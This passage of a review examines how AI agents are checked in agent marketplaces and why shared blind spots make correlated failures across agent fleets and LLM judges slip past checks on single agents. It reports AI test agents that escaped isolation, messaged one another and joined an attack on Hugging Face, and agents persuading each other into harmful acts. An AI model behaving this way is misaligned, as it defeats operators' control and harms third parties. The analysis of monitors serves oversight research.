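Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing which account had first sent money to each one and flagging those with a common source. This test can produce false alarms, for example by grouping unrelated customers of an exchange that pays out from one ordinary wallet. But the ratings are also some evidence of coordination, because the largest groups moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores and tags. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 payments in the digital dollar USDC require. The researchers did not establish whether false ratings had caused anyone a loss.

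### More evidence for higher stakes

Hu and Rong would not let an agent rely on ratings for anything important. They sort actions into four tiers by how much harm each could do.

| Tier | Typical action | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Public searches, drafts | Claims and any available credentials; read-only access |
| T1 | Small, reversible payments | Signed authorisation, narrow permissions, receipts, a small refundable bond |
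| T2 | Actions with serious consequences | Proof, attestation or agreement among several checkers; a deposit matched to the worst loss; a permanent record |
| T3 | Actions that put lives at risk | All of the above, plus official credentials, human approval, backup systems and limits nobody can override |

The platform blocks any action above an agent's current tier until the agent has passed the stricter checks. An agent goes back on probation if its model or owner changes.

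The leaflet example shows that choosing the tier can be hard. The translation belongs in T3 because a missing "not" could start a fire, but its $5 price suggests T1. Somebody has to recognise the risk before the job begins.

Hu and Rong argue for combining mechanisms because each one covers gaps in the others. The benefit depends on whether the mechanisms miss the same bad jobs. Three checks that each miss one bad job in ten let through one in a thousand if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same jobs. A rerun, a proof and an attestation of the same model all accept the mistranslated leaflet, so buying all three would not protect the shop from it. A proof, a deposit and a Spanish-speaking reader would be a better combination. The proof would show if the translator had used a cheaper model, the deposit would discourage the translator from taking the money and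 sending nothing, and the reader could catch the missing word.

This supports layering, as long as the layers check different things. ERC-8004 allows such combinations but does not require them, and Hu and Rong note that its benefits are optional unless clients insist on them. Because it has no official validation registry, it currently offers mainly self-descriptions and unreliable ratings, which would be enough for T0 at most.

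### Looking at agents together

Even a full set of layers would assess agents one at a time, because each rating or check applies to a single agent's number. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion objected that an agent's registered identity does not include its language model, so a client may not know whether two agents run on the same one.

The tiers have a similar weakness, because they depend on the harm that one action could do. Each of the 10,000 purchases of trainers described earlier would count as a small payment under T1, although together they add up to $2 million. Hu and Rong suggest that reputation systems should flag correlated ratings, but that would compare the reviewers, so agents with honest reviews could still act alike without being flagged.

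Anyone can use the public records to study the agents together. Xiong and colleagues found only 14,530 different descriptions among the 98,702 agents with usable ones, and the 50 most common covered 77.3% of those agents. On BNB Smart Chain, 91.2% of agents with a usable description advertised trading, and most of these used one of two templates. Similar descriptions do not prove similar behaviour, and many of these agents may never have traded. Still, a client who looked up one of them would not have learned that thousands of others had almost the same description.

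Agents that serve the same public model through Sable would all have the same commitment, so a reader of many proofs could also count how many agents share a model. ERC-8004 does not provide for such a count or for any limit based on it.

Some later proposals add checks on individual agents. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines separate checks for an agent's wallet, website and contract code, among other things. *Composition Note* (Wu, Zwicker and Merlini) combines five components into a more complete proof of what an agent did.

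*AgentValve* (2026) instead sets a limit for a whole group of identities. An attacker can invent new members and have them extend any amount of credit to one another, but this does not increase the credit that honest agents extend to the group. If honest agents are willing to risk $500 on the group, a thousand invented members have to share that $500. This is the same idea as in the reputation functions that treat ratings as pipes of limited width. It restricts what a cheat can gain from false names, but it would not slow the rush for trainers, because the 10,000 buyers are separate people, each with a legitimate $200 to spend.

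Another participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion proposed a standard way for agents to report failures on the ledger. If hundreds of agents reported the same fault on the same morning, anyone reading the reports could see that they had failed together, but only after the harm had begun.

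## Why checking every counterparty does not bound the whole

A rating or a proof helps a buyer's agent judge how likely one seller is to fail. Collective harm also depends on how many sellers fail at the same time, and a check on one seller gives no information about that.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) warn in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good behaviour by the parts of a system does not always produce good behaviour by the whole. Franco and Gershenson (2026) state in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that agents which are provably safe on their own can still be unsafe as a group. For example, one agent may be able to access customer records but not contact outsiders, while another can e-mail anyone but cannot access the records. Together they can leak the records, though neither could do so alone.

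Neither agent in that example has to break down, but the argument also applies when agents do. Suppose every check is perfect, so buyers know the true failure rate of each of 1,000 sellers, and each seller fails on 1% of days. An average of ten sellers then fail per day. If the sellers take turns, exactly ten fail every day, but if they fail in batches of 100, then 100 fail on one day in ten and none fail on the other nine. The individual rates are the same in both cases. From those rates, buyers can conclude only that 100 or more sellers fail on at most 10% of days, because a higher share would push the daily average over ten.

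### Two populations with the same records

Consider two populations of 1,000 agents each, in which every agent fails on 1% of days. In the independent population, each agent's failures are unrelated to the others'. In the synchronised population, all 1,000 agents fail on the same days, perhaps because they run on the same model.

| | Independent population | Synchronised population |
|---|---|---|
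| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| One agent's expected failures in 1,000 days | 10 | 10 |
| Days with no failures | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Days with 20 or more failures | About 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Days with 100 or more failures | Fewer than 1 in 10⁶⁰ | 1 in 100 |

The individual records are the same in both populations, as they were for the 100 sellers in the discussion of reputation. But 100 simultaneous failures are practically impossible in the independent population and should happen three or four times a year in the synchronised one.

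If the harm from each failure simply adds up, the average harm is the same in both populations. The difference matters when others can cover for only a limited number of failures at once. Suppose spare sellers can take over the work of 50 failed ones. The independent population would almost never need more, but on one day in 100 the synchronised population would leave the customers of 950 sellers with nobody to serve them.

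### Partial correlation

Real populations probably lie between these extremes. If *p* is each agent's failure rate, *N* is the number of agents, and *ρ* is the average correlation between two agents' failures, the share of agents that fail on a given day has a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *ρ*)/*N* + *ρ*].

The correlation *ρ* is 0 if agents fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The formula comes from adding the variation of each agent, *p*(1 − *p*), and the shared variation of each pair, *ρp*(1 − *p*). A large population has far more pairs than agents, so the shared variation soon makes up most of the total.

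A correlation of 0.1 sounds small. With *p* at 1%, it means that when one agent fails, the chance that another particular agent fails on the same day is about 11% instead of 1%. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, shows how far the failing share typically strays from its average of 1%. Here it is in percentage points:

| Number of agents | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.01 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 1 |
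|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 9.9 |

When agents are independent, the failing share varies much less in a larger population. With a correlation of 0.1, going from 1,000 agents to a million barely reduces that variation, because the term *ρ* inside the brackets does not shrink as *N* grows. At that correlation, the failing share among 1,000 agents varies about as much as it would among ten independent ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split between a part that shrinks as *N* grows and a floor that does not, and reports measurements of positive correlation among language models that made trading decisions.

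Two populations with about the same variance in daily failures can have very different worst days. Suppose 1,000 agents all fail together on one day in 1,000, and on other days each fails independently about 0.9% of the time. In a second population of the same size, about 110 agents fail on 9% of days and almost none fail on the rest. Both populations have a failure rate of about 1% and a correlation of about 0.1, but the first market needs to survive a rare collapse, while the second needs to cope with frequent medium-sized failures.

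### Three routes to acting together

Agents can fail or misbehave together through a common cause, through mutual adaptation, or because something spreads from one agent to another. Darius and colleagues make a similar distinction in their smart electricity grid scenario, where they treat herding by trading agents and silent collusion on prices as separate patterns.

When the agents' behaviour has a common cause, they need not have any contact with each other. The 10,000 shopping agents that rushed to buy the same trainers were all waiting for the same price cut. A shared language model, prompt or news feed can have the same effect. Each agent would act the same way if it were the only one in the market, so watching agents one at a time would reveal nothing unusual.

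In mutual adaptation, agents respond to the results of each other's behaviour without exchanging messages. Sellers' pricing programs can learn this way to keep prices high. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026) gives the example of 100 fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a catch. The captains who turned back now have a reason to ignore the next warning, although nobody persuaded them to and they need not be alike. An inspector who interviewed all 100 captains on the first morning would have found 90 careful ones but could not have told how long they would stay careful.

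A fault, a planted instruction or a plan spreads only through contact, when one agent passes it to another, which passes it on. As with prompt injection, a partner's good record gives little protection.

The distinction affects which remedy works. Running different models would help against a fault in one of them but might not lower high prices, since different pricing programs can still adapt to each other. Cutting off messages between agents would stop problems that spread through those messages, but not a rush caused by a public price cut.

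### The threshold for spread

How far a fault spreads depends on the number of contacts each agent has, multiplied by the chance of passing the fault to each contact. If the product is below 1, each affected agent passes the fault to fewer than one other on average, and the chain soon ends. If it is above 1, the fault can reach a large part of the population. The table shows outcomes for a fault that starts in one agent in a large population with random contacts.

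| Contacts | Chance of passing it on | Product | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 2 agents affected on average |
| 10 | 9% | 0.9 | 10 agents affected on average |
| 10 | 12% | 1.2 | 31% of all agents, if it takes off |
| 10 | 20% | 2.0 | 80% of all agents, if it takes off |

With a product of 0.9, about ten agents are affected whether the population has 10,000 members or a million. With a product of 1.2, about two faults in three die out early by chance, and the rest each reach 3,100 agents in a population of 10,000, or 310,000 in a population of a million.

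A small change near the threshold can therefore have a large effect. If a platform allowed each agent 14 contacts instead of 10, the product would rise from 0.9 to 1.26 without any agent becoming less reliable.

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

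### A model of a whole fleet

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study what happens when an organisation runs a fleet of agents that usually share one underlying model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

In the basic example, each agent's own errors cause an average of 0.15 units of harm per episode of work. In 3% of episodes, a shock such as a bad model update also hits every agent at once and causes one more unit of harm per agent. The expected harm per agent is therefore 0.15 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.18 units per episode.

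Nagaraj and Lee then calculate the expected shortfall, here the average harm in the worst 5% of episodes. In a very large fleet, the agents' own errors average out to 0.15 per agent in every episode. Shocks occur in 3% of episodes, and these make up three-fifths of the worst 5%. The expected shortfall is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.15 = 0.75 per agent, more than four times the expected harm.

Adding agents does not bring this figure below 0.75. In a simulation with 2,048 agents, it was 0.752. Without the shock, the worst episodes would become steadily milder as the fleet grew, and the figure would approach 0.15. An operator that multiplied the expected harm of one agent by the size of its fleet would get the right long-run average but be poorly prepared for a bad episode.

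Nagaraj and Lee consider dividing the fleet into segments with no contact between them to contain faults that spread. If the product of contacts and transmission is 2, an outbreak can reach 80% of an undivided fleet. With 16 equal segments, it can reach only 5%, because it stays in the segment where it began. An attacker who plants the fault in all 16 segments can still reach 80% of the fleet.

The segments also have to block every channel. Suppose an operator measures how a technical exploit could spread through shared passwords and tools and finds a product of 0.8, which looks safe on its own. Agents can also talk each other into harmful actions. If persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. If it adds 0.8, the total is 1.6 and the outbreak can reach 64%.

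Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent talked into a harmful action can also pass on the technical exploit. If it can pass on only the persuasion, the outcome depends on the larger number alone, and a fleet with 0.8 and 0.4 stays below the threshold. Nagaraj and Lee consider the sum the more cautious figure for an audit.

Some harm is irreversible, such as the deletion of a database with no backup. In another example, Nagaraj and Lee put the expected shortfall from such harm at 0.304 units per agent when the shock can affect the whole fleet. Their formula gives 0.157 when it can affect only half of the agents. Removing the dangerous permission also lowers the figure. Later review does not, because they assume it always comes too late. Review would help if a reviewer could stop some of the actions in time.

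### Different models, same bad day

Nagaraj and Lee show that running different models, the obvious remedy for a shared fault, may not be enough when agents respond to each other. They assume that each agent's harm rises by a fraction *λ* of the average harm caused by the others, for example because it becomes more aggressive when they do. This multiplies the whole fleet's harm by 1/(1 − *λ*). If *λ* is one half, harm doubles, and the expected shortfall in the basic example rises from 0.75 to 1.5.

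A constant *λ* only magnifies existing shocks. If every agent runs on a different model and makes independent errors, imitation raises the average harm a large fleet causes, but the fleet has no unusually bad episodes.

That changes if agents copy each other more under stress. Suppose *λ* is 0.1 in normal conditions and rises to 0.6 in the 3% of episodes that are stressful. Average harm per agent then rises from 0.167 in a normal episode to 0.375 in a stressful one, and the expected shortfall is 0.292, compared with expected harm of 0.173. The agents share no model, prompt or tool, so every one of them could pass an inspection for shared components, but adding more agents would still not average out the bad episodes.

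Separating the agents into groups that face different conditions reduces this excess, but only slowly, from 0.119 with one group to 0.023 with 16 groups and 0.011 with 64. The groups must also come under stress at different times, which is difficult to arrange if the whole market panics.

Nagaraj and Lee describe the claim that agents copy each other more under stress as a conjecture that no experiment has tested. They cite a 2025 study by Hansen and Lee, who repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of finance professionals. The models acted on their private information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They began to follow the crowd when the researchers told them to maximise profit and following it was profitable. This suggests that *λ* is low by default but depends on instructions, which the operator can change.

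All the numbers in these examples are illustrative. The simulations use the same assumptions as the formulas, so the close match between them confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real agents. Nagaraj and Lee say estimating the real values is largely an unsolved problem. Their results show which features of a fleet can matter, but not how much risk any existing fleet carries.

### When checks on single agents help

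Bilateral verification still gives some protection against collective harm, because lower individual failure rates tighten the guarantee described earlier. If checks cut every seller's failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, days with 100 or more failures can make up at most 1% of all days instead of 10%. In the synchronised population, such days would become ten times rarer, although all 1,000 agents would still fail on each of them.

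Checks can be much more effective against spread. Suppose the product is 2, and each agent inspects incoming messages before acting on them. If inspection stops 40% of the transmissions that would otherwise succeed, the product falls to 1.2 and an outbreak can still reach 31% of the population. If it stops 60%, the product falls to 0.8 and the fault dies out after affecting five agents on average. This works even if no agent knows anything about the population.

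The inspections have to fail independently, however. With ten contacts per agent and an 8% chance that a harmful message gets through, the product is 0.8. But if all the agents inspect messages with the same model, 92% of harmful messages might fool none of them and the other 8% might fool every one. The average is still 8%, but for a message that fools every agent the product is ten, and such a message can reach nearly the whole population. Someone who measured only the average would wrongly conclude that this population was safe.

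Hard limits also help, because they add up to a maximum for the whole group, as the $200 shopping mandates did.

A check can also examine what the agents have in common. In Nagaraj and Lee's basic example, suppose testing the shared model cuts the chance of a shock from 3% to 1%. The expected shortfall falls from 0.75 to 0.35. Halving the harm from every agent's own errors would lower the expected harm by more than three times as much, but would reduce the expected shortfall only to 0.675. When agents share a model, one good test of that model therefore does more to limit bad episodes than many checks on individual agents.

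In an open market, it is hard to get anyone to pay for that test. A buyer who tests a seller's model thoroughly protects everyone who deals with any agent on the same model but bears the whole cost, so each buyer does better if someone else does the testing. The buyer may also not be able to find out which model the seller uses. Nagaraj and Lee recommend that the operator of a fleet keep a register of every agent's model, prompts, tools and passwords, since two agents on different models make a safer pair than two equally capable agents on the same one.

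### Who can measure the correlation

A buyer who has dealt with only one agent cannot calculate how its failures correlate with another's. Dealing with two helps only a little. If two agents each fail on 1% of days with a correlation of 0.1, a buyer who uses both every day should expect 0.4 joint failures in a year, compared with 0.04 if the agents were independent. The most likely number is zero in both cases, so a year of records will usually not show the buyer whether the failures are correlated.

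An observer with everyone's records can do better by calculating the share of agents that failed each day and measuring how much that share varies. If there are 1,000 agents and the share averages 1% with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, the variance formula gives a correlation of about 0.1. A marketplace or payment network could make this calculation from records it already holds, if it keeps the date of each failure.

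Even complete records can miss a rare event. If all the agents fail together on one day in 1,000, there is a 69% chance that a full year of records contains no such day, in which case the estimated correlation would be close to zero. Nagaraj and Lee make the same point about fleets, where an operator may have only ever seen one fleet-wide failure, or none.

One proposal is to compare two estimates of risk instead of relying on past failures alone. The first builds up from each agent's permissions and the controls around it. The second starts from a few figures for the whole fleet, such as how many agents share a model and how long they run without human review. If the fleet-wide figures capture all the important causes, the two should agree, and a lasting gap suggests that something is missing. In a simulated example, the fleet-wide figures accounted for 95% of the variation in risk when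 nothing was missing and 53% when the researchers added a hidden cause.

A shared fault, an outbreak and mutual imitation can all cause the same pattern of many failures on one day, so we cannot identify the hidden cause from the gap. To tell them apart, someone has to deliberately change the conditions, for example by stopping half of the agents from messaging the others and checking whether failures in the two halves still coincide.

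A company can run this test on its own fleet of agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, distinguish such fleets from platforms that several organisations share under agreed rules, and from open networks with no central authority. On a shared platform, the rules would have to permit the test. On an open network, no single organisation has all the records or the power to separate the agents. Open networks are also where Reid and colleagues expect failures across whole populations of agents.

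## When agents check one another's work

Checks between agents can stop errors from spreading only if the agents actually do the checks and different checkers miss different errors. Recent experiments with language models have tested both conditions.

### A game in which every check costs a coin

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how much agents trust a partner by charging them for each check. In its Escape Room Survival Game, four agents need a four-part password, and each part is the answer to a simple sum. Each agent knows only one of the sums. For the other three, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.

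In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see another sum and solve it, or volunteer a password, which may include answers it has not seen. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, a randomly chosen agent dies. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and the others score nothing.

Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that made it answer wrongly in certain games. The others had to infer when this happened, for example from the death of a volunteer or from a check that gave a different answer.

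Some models check often no matter who their partners are, so Chen also ran each model without memory of earlier games as a baseline. If a model checks less with memory than without it, the partner's record is the likely reason.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory and a reliable D | Change | With memory, after D failed in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | −73% | 2.1 |
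| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | −58% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | −85% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | −76% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | −41% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | −8% | 5.2 |

The four more capable models learned to check a reliable team much less. GPT-5.4-mini, which checked little to begin with, reduced its checking less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

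When D gave a wrong answer in the first game, the models reacted differently. GPT-5.1 aimed 7% of its checks at D's sum without memory and 48% after the failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 3% to 28%. The two Claude models kept the share at about a quarter, which matches an even spread over the four sums, and Chen concludes that they re-checked the whole team. This fits Opus, which made more checks than with a reliable D, but it fits Sonnet less well, because Sonnet made 2.2 checks per game whether or not D had failed in the first game. Sonnet's checks did rise to 2.9 per game when D failed in games four and five after three correct answers.

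Chen also tested whether the timing of failures matters. When D failed in games one and two, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in games one and five. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks was almost the same, so timing affected which agents these models checked more than how often they checked. First impressions may explain part of the difference. When D failed in games four and five, Opus aimed 39% of its checks in the last three games at D, compared with 55% when the two consecutive failures came at the start.

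### Why constant checking did badly

Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game across the runs in which D sometimes failed, three times as many as GPT-5.1. Yet Flash's agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1's. The checks did protect Flash's agents from wrong passwords, which caused 1% of their deaths, but the other 99% happened because nobody volunteered.

The rules of the game explain much of this. Suppose an agent with four coins is sure of every answer except D's, which is wrong with probability *q*. If it volunteers at once, it can expect 4(1 − *q*) coins. If it checks first, it will have three coins and the right answer, but the check takes up the round. Unless another agent volunteers that round, one of the four dies at random, so the agent has a three in four chance of surviving to use the answer. Checking first therefore yields an average of 3 × 3/4 = 2.25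 coins, which is better than volunteering at once only if *q* is above about 44%.

Chen's game shows that a rule requiring agents to check everything can do harm when delay causes large losses. It is not evidence against careful checking in general, since an agent buying a phone would rarely lose so much by waiting a few minutes. The best policy also depended on how reliable D was. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 coins per game with a reliable D, almost the same as GPT-5.1, but only 1.92 when D failed in the first two games. Sonnet scored 3.08 with a reliable D and 2.71 when D failed in those games.

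These results come from ten runs for each pattern of failures and five for the reliable D. The sums had only one or two digits, and D followed its script whatever the others did. A partner could milk its reputation by playing ten honest games and then cheating once the others check it less.

### When nobody suggests a check

In every round of Chen's game, checking was one of three listed actions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied agents that had to think of checking themselves. Each agent worked for a different principal and had its own files, tools and passwords, which the others could not see. The study covered more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, shopping and contract negotiations, with newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

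The researchers found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes redo a calculation. In one task, a team had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup final, and only one of its agents could reach the web. That agent tried its built-in tool twice without success and reported that it could not look anything up. It never tried a direct web request from the command line, which worked for an agent in another run, and the team scored zero.

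Some agents noticed a contradiction but did not act on it properly. An agent for an escrow service, which holds a buyer's money until delivery, had to settle a dispute over $428. The buyer and the seller gave different tracking numbers, and the buyer's showed a delivery to the wrong address. The agent saw the mismatch and did not pay the seller. But it also refused to refund the buyer, because it accepted the seller's unsupported claim that the parcel had gone to the right postcode, even though the seller's own record gave a different one.

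Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on software agents to label the logs, so they may have missed some checks. They make claims about which failures occur, not how common each one is. Even so, their results differ sharply from those of Chen's game, and the most likely explanation is that Chen's agents checked because the game offered checking as a move. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that verification happened when the rules enforced it, for example when a program compared two sets of results and rejected any that differed. Marketplace operators who want agents to check each other should therefore build the check into the transaction.

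### Programs written apart that failed together

Chen's agents could find D's mistakes easily because the sums were simple and D's errors came from a script. A check is less useful if the checker would have made the same mistake. Engineers studied this problem long before language models, in their work on N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Such a system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

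Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and did not allow them to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

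The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right results more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Several programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the programs that shared them came from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places without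 copying each other.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. The original paper covered one small program and concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Combining 23 language models with five agent systems and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

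Voting still helped. A single program failed an average of 387 times in a million, while a group of three that used the majority answer failed an average of 131 times, a reduction of two-thirds. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have removed more than 99.9% of the failures and left fewer than one per group. Results also varied widely between groups, and 68% of all possible groups of three had no failures at all.

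Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the common faults they found. If the specification is the cause, using more models will not fix the problem, because they all read the same one.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the recorded answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

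Models from the same company agreed more often on their wrong answers, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

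Suppose a second model answers the same questions as the first and flags any answer that differs from its own. It misses an error only when it gives the same wrong answer. If it is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the first model is wrong, and picks at random among three wrong options, it misses about 3% of the first model's errors. But hard questions tend to be hard for both models. If the second model is also wrong on half of the questions the first got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the errors.

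Many developers use a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer. The overestimate was larger for models from the judge's own company or family.

Using a judge from another company does not remove the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They measured each model's similarity to the judge by how often the two agreed on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, minus the agreement expected by chance from two independent models of the same accuracy. This correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the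 time will often agree even if their errors are unrelated.

Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it. Part of the reason is that similar models were often more accurate, but the relationship remained after controlling for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B had been more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

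Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as they became more capable. This makes shared errors harder to avoid, because a buyer's agent would normally choose the most capable checker available.

### What a second or third checker adds

As with the checks on the translated leaflet, extra checkers help much more if their misses are independent than if they all miss the same errors. Real checkers probably fall between these extremes, with some errors getting past all of them and others getting past only some.

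The table shows how many errors get past every checker. Each checker misses 10% of errors on its own, and the checkers miss errors independently outside the shared blind spot.

| Checkers | No shared blind spot | 1% of errors deceive all | 5% deceive all | Identical checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10% |

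Even a shared blind spot of 1% makes three checkers miss about ten times as many errors as they would if they failed independently. Adding checkers beyond the second or third achieves almost nothing, much as the shared part of the variance formula does not shrink when a population grows.

Extra checkers can also block good work. If three checkers each wrongly reject 5% of good jobs, their mistakes are independent, and any one of them can stop a job, they reject about 14% of good jobs. Requiring two of the three to object cuts this to 0.7%, but lets through 2.8% of bad jobs instead of 0.1%. As in Chen's game, more caution has a drawback, and the right rule depends on which mistake does more harm.

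Testing each checker separately can't reveal the blind spot, because every checker in the table has the same 10% miss rate. An operator could instead plant 1,000 known errors and count how many get past all three. About one should get through if the checkers are independent, compared with about 11 if they have a blind spot of 1% and about 50 if it is 5%. The planted errors must resemble real ones, though, and an operator may not think of the errors that no model notices.

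### Cross-checking in AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy on a public ledger where agents owned by different people write the rules for their joint tasks as smart contracts. Executors, which carry out the tasks, must commit to a record of their work before anyone evaluates it, so they cannot invent a better record later. Two scorers then look for anomalies, and there is a further cross-check before payment. The system can freeze suspicious work automatically.

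These checks work well for catching a single compromised executor whose results stand out. They would be less effective if the executors' errors were correlated, for example because they all ran on one model. If they all misread an instruction in the same way, their results would agree, and comparing them would not expose the mistake. Two scorers on that same model might also approve it, for the reasons that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found with judges.

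Ruan and Zhang's main claim is that if every agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable people, the agents' collective behaviour will match what people want. This accountability may discourage owners from cheating, but agents can share errors whatever their owners intend, for example when a thousand reasonable owners all choose the same popular model.

The ledger would help investigators after a joint failure because it records which services work together on which tasks. It does not show what happens inside each service. Ruan and Zhang say that showing this would require attestation by secure hardware. Two executors could therefore look independent on the ledger but run on the same model. The ERC-8004 registries have the same limitation.

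### How much mixing models helps

The usual remedy is to use a checker from a different provider. The evidence supports this, but the benefit is limited. In the first data set that Kim and colleagues studied, models agreed on their wrong answers 27 percentage points more often than chance, and having the same provider accounted for only about 2 points. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models varied more in their behaviour than programs from the same model, but they still failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

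Some pairs of models are much less alike than others, so it may be worth choosing them by measured similarity instead of by brand. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked 38 models the same 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They then compressed pairs of answers together, much as a zip file does. Two texts that share patterns compress to a smaller size, so the size shows how alike they are. They also adjusted for similarities that came only from how often each character appeared.

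Tieman and Markou next compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions. On their scale, 0 means that two models shared wrong answers only as often as expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum. The most alike pairs averaged 0.167 and the least alike 0.086, which is 48% lower but still above chance. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. The result shows which pairs shared fewer errors in the past, but the researchers have not yet tested whether a team of dissimilar models works better.

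A weaker checker can add more than a second strong one if it tends to miss different errors. Suppose two strong checkers each miss 5% of errors, and 4% of all errors get past both. If the second checker instead misses 10%, but independently of the first, only 0.5% get past both, so a buyer who ranks checkers by accuracy alone would choose the worse pair.

Changing the method of checking may help more than changing the model. A program can compare an invoice with an order, and an agent can open the original document instead of relying on its partner's summary. Knight and Leveson recommended something similar in 1986. They pointed out that hardware designers look for ways all their backup parts could fail together and design against those, rather than trusting chance to make the parts different.

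### Many checkers with the same opinion

Each buyer or employer can improve its own checks by choosing a better model, but this may not help the people its checks reject. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with up to 20 firms recruiting for the same job, where each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms ranked applicants at random.

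Some of those applicants were probably a poor match for the job, and 20 careful human recruiters might have rejected many of them too. The rest had little to gain from applying to more firms, because models that misjudge an applicant in the same way will all reject that person.

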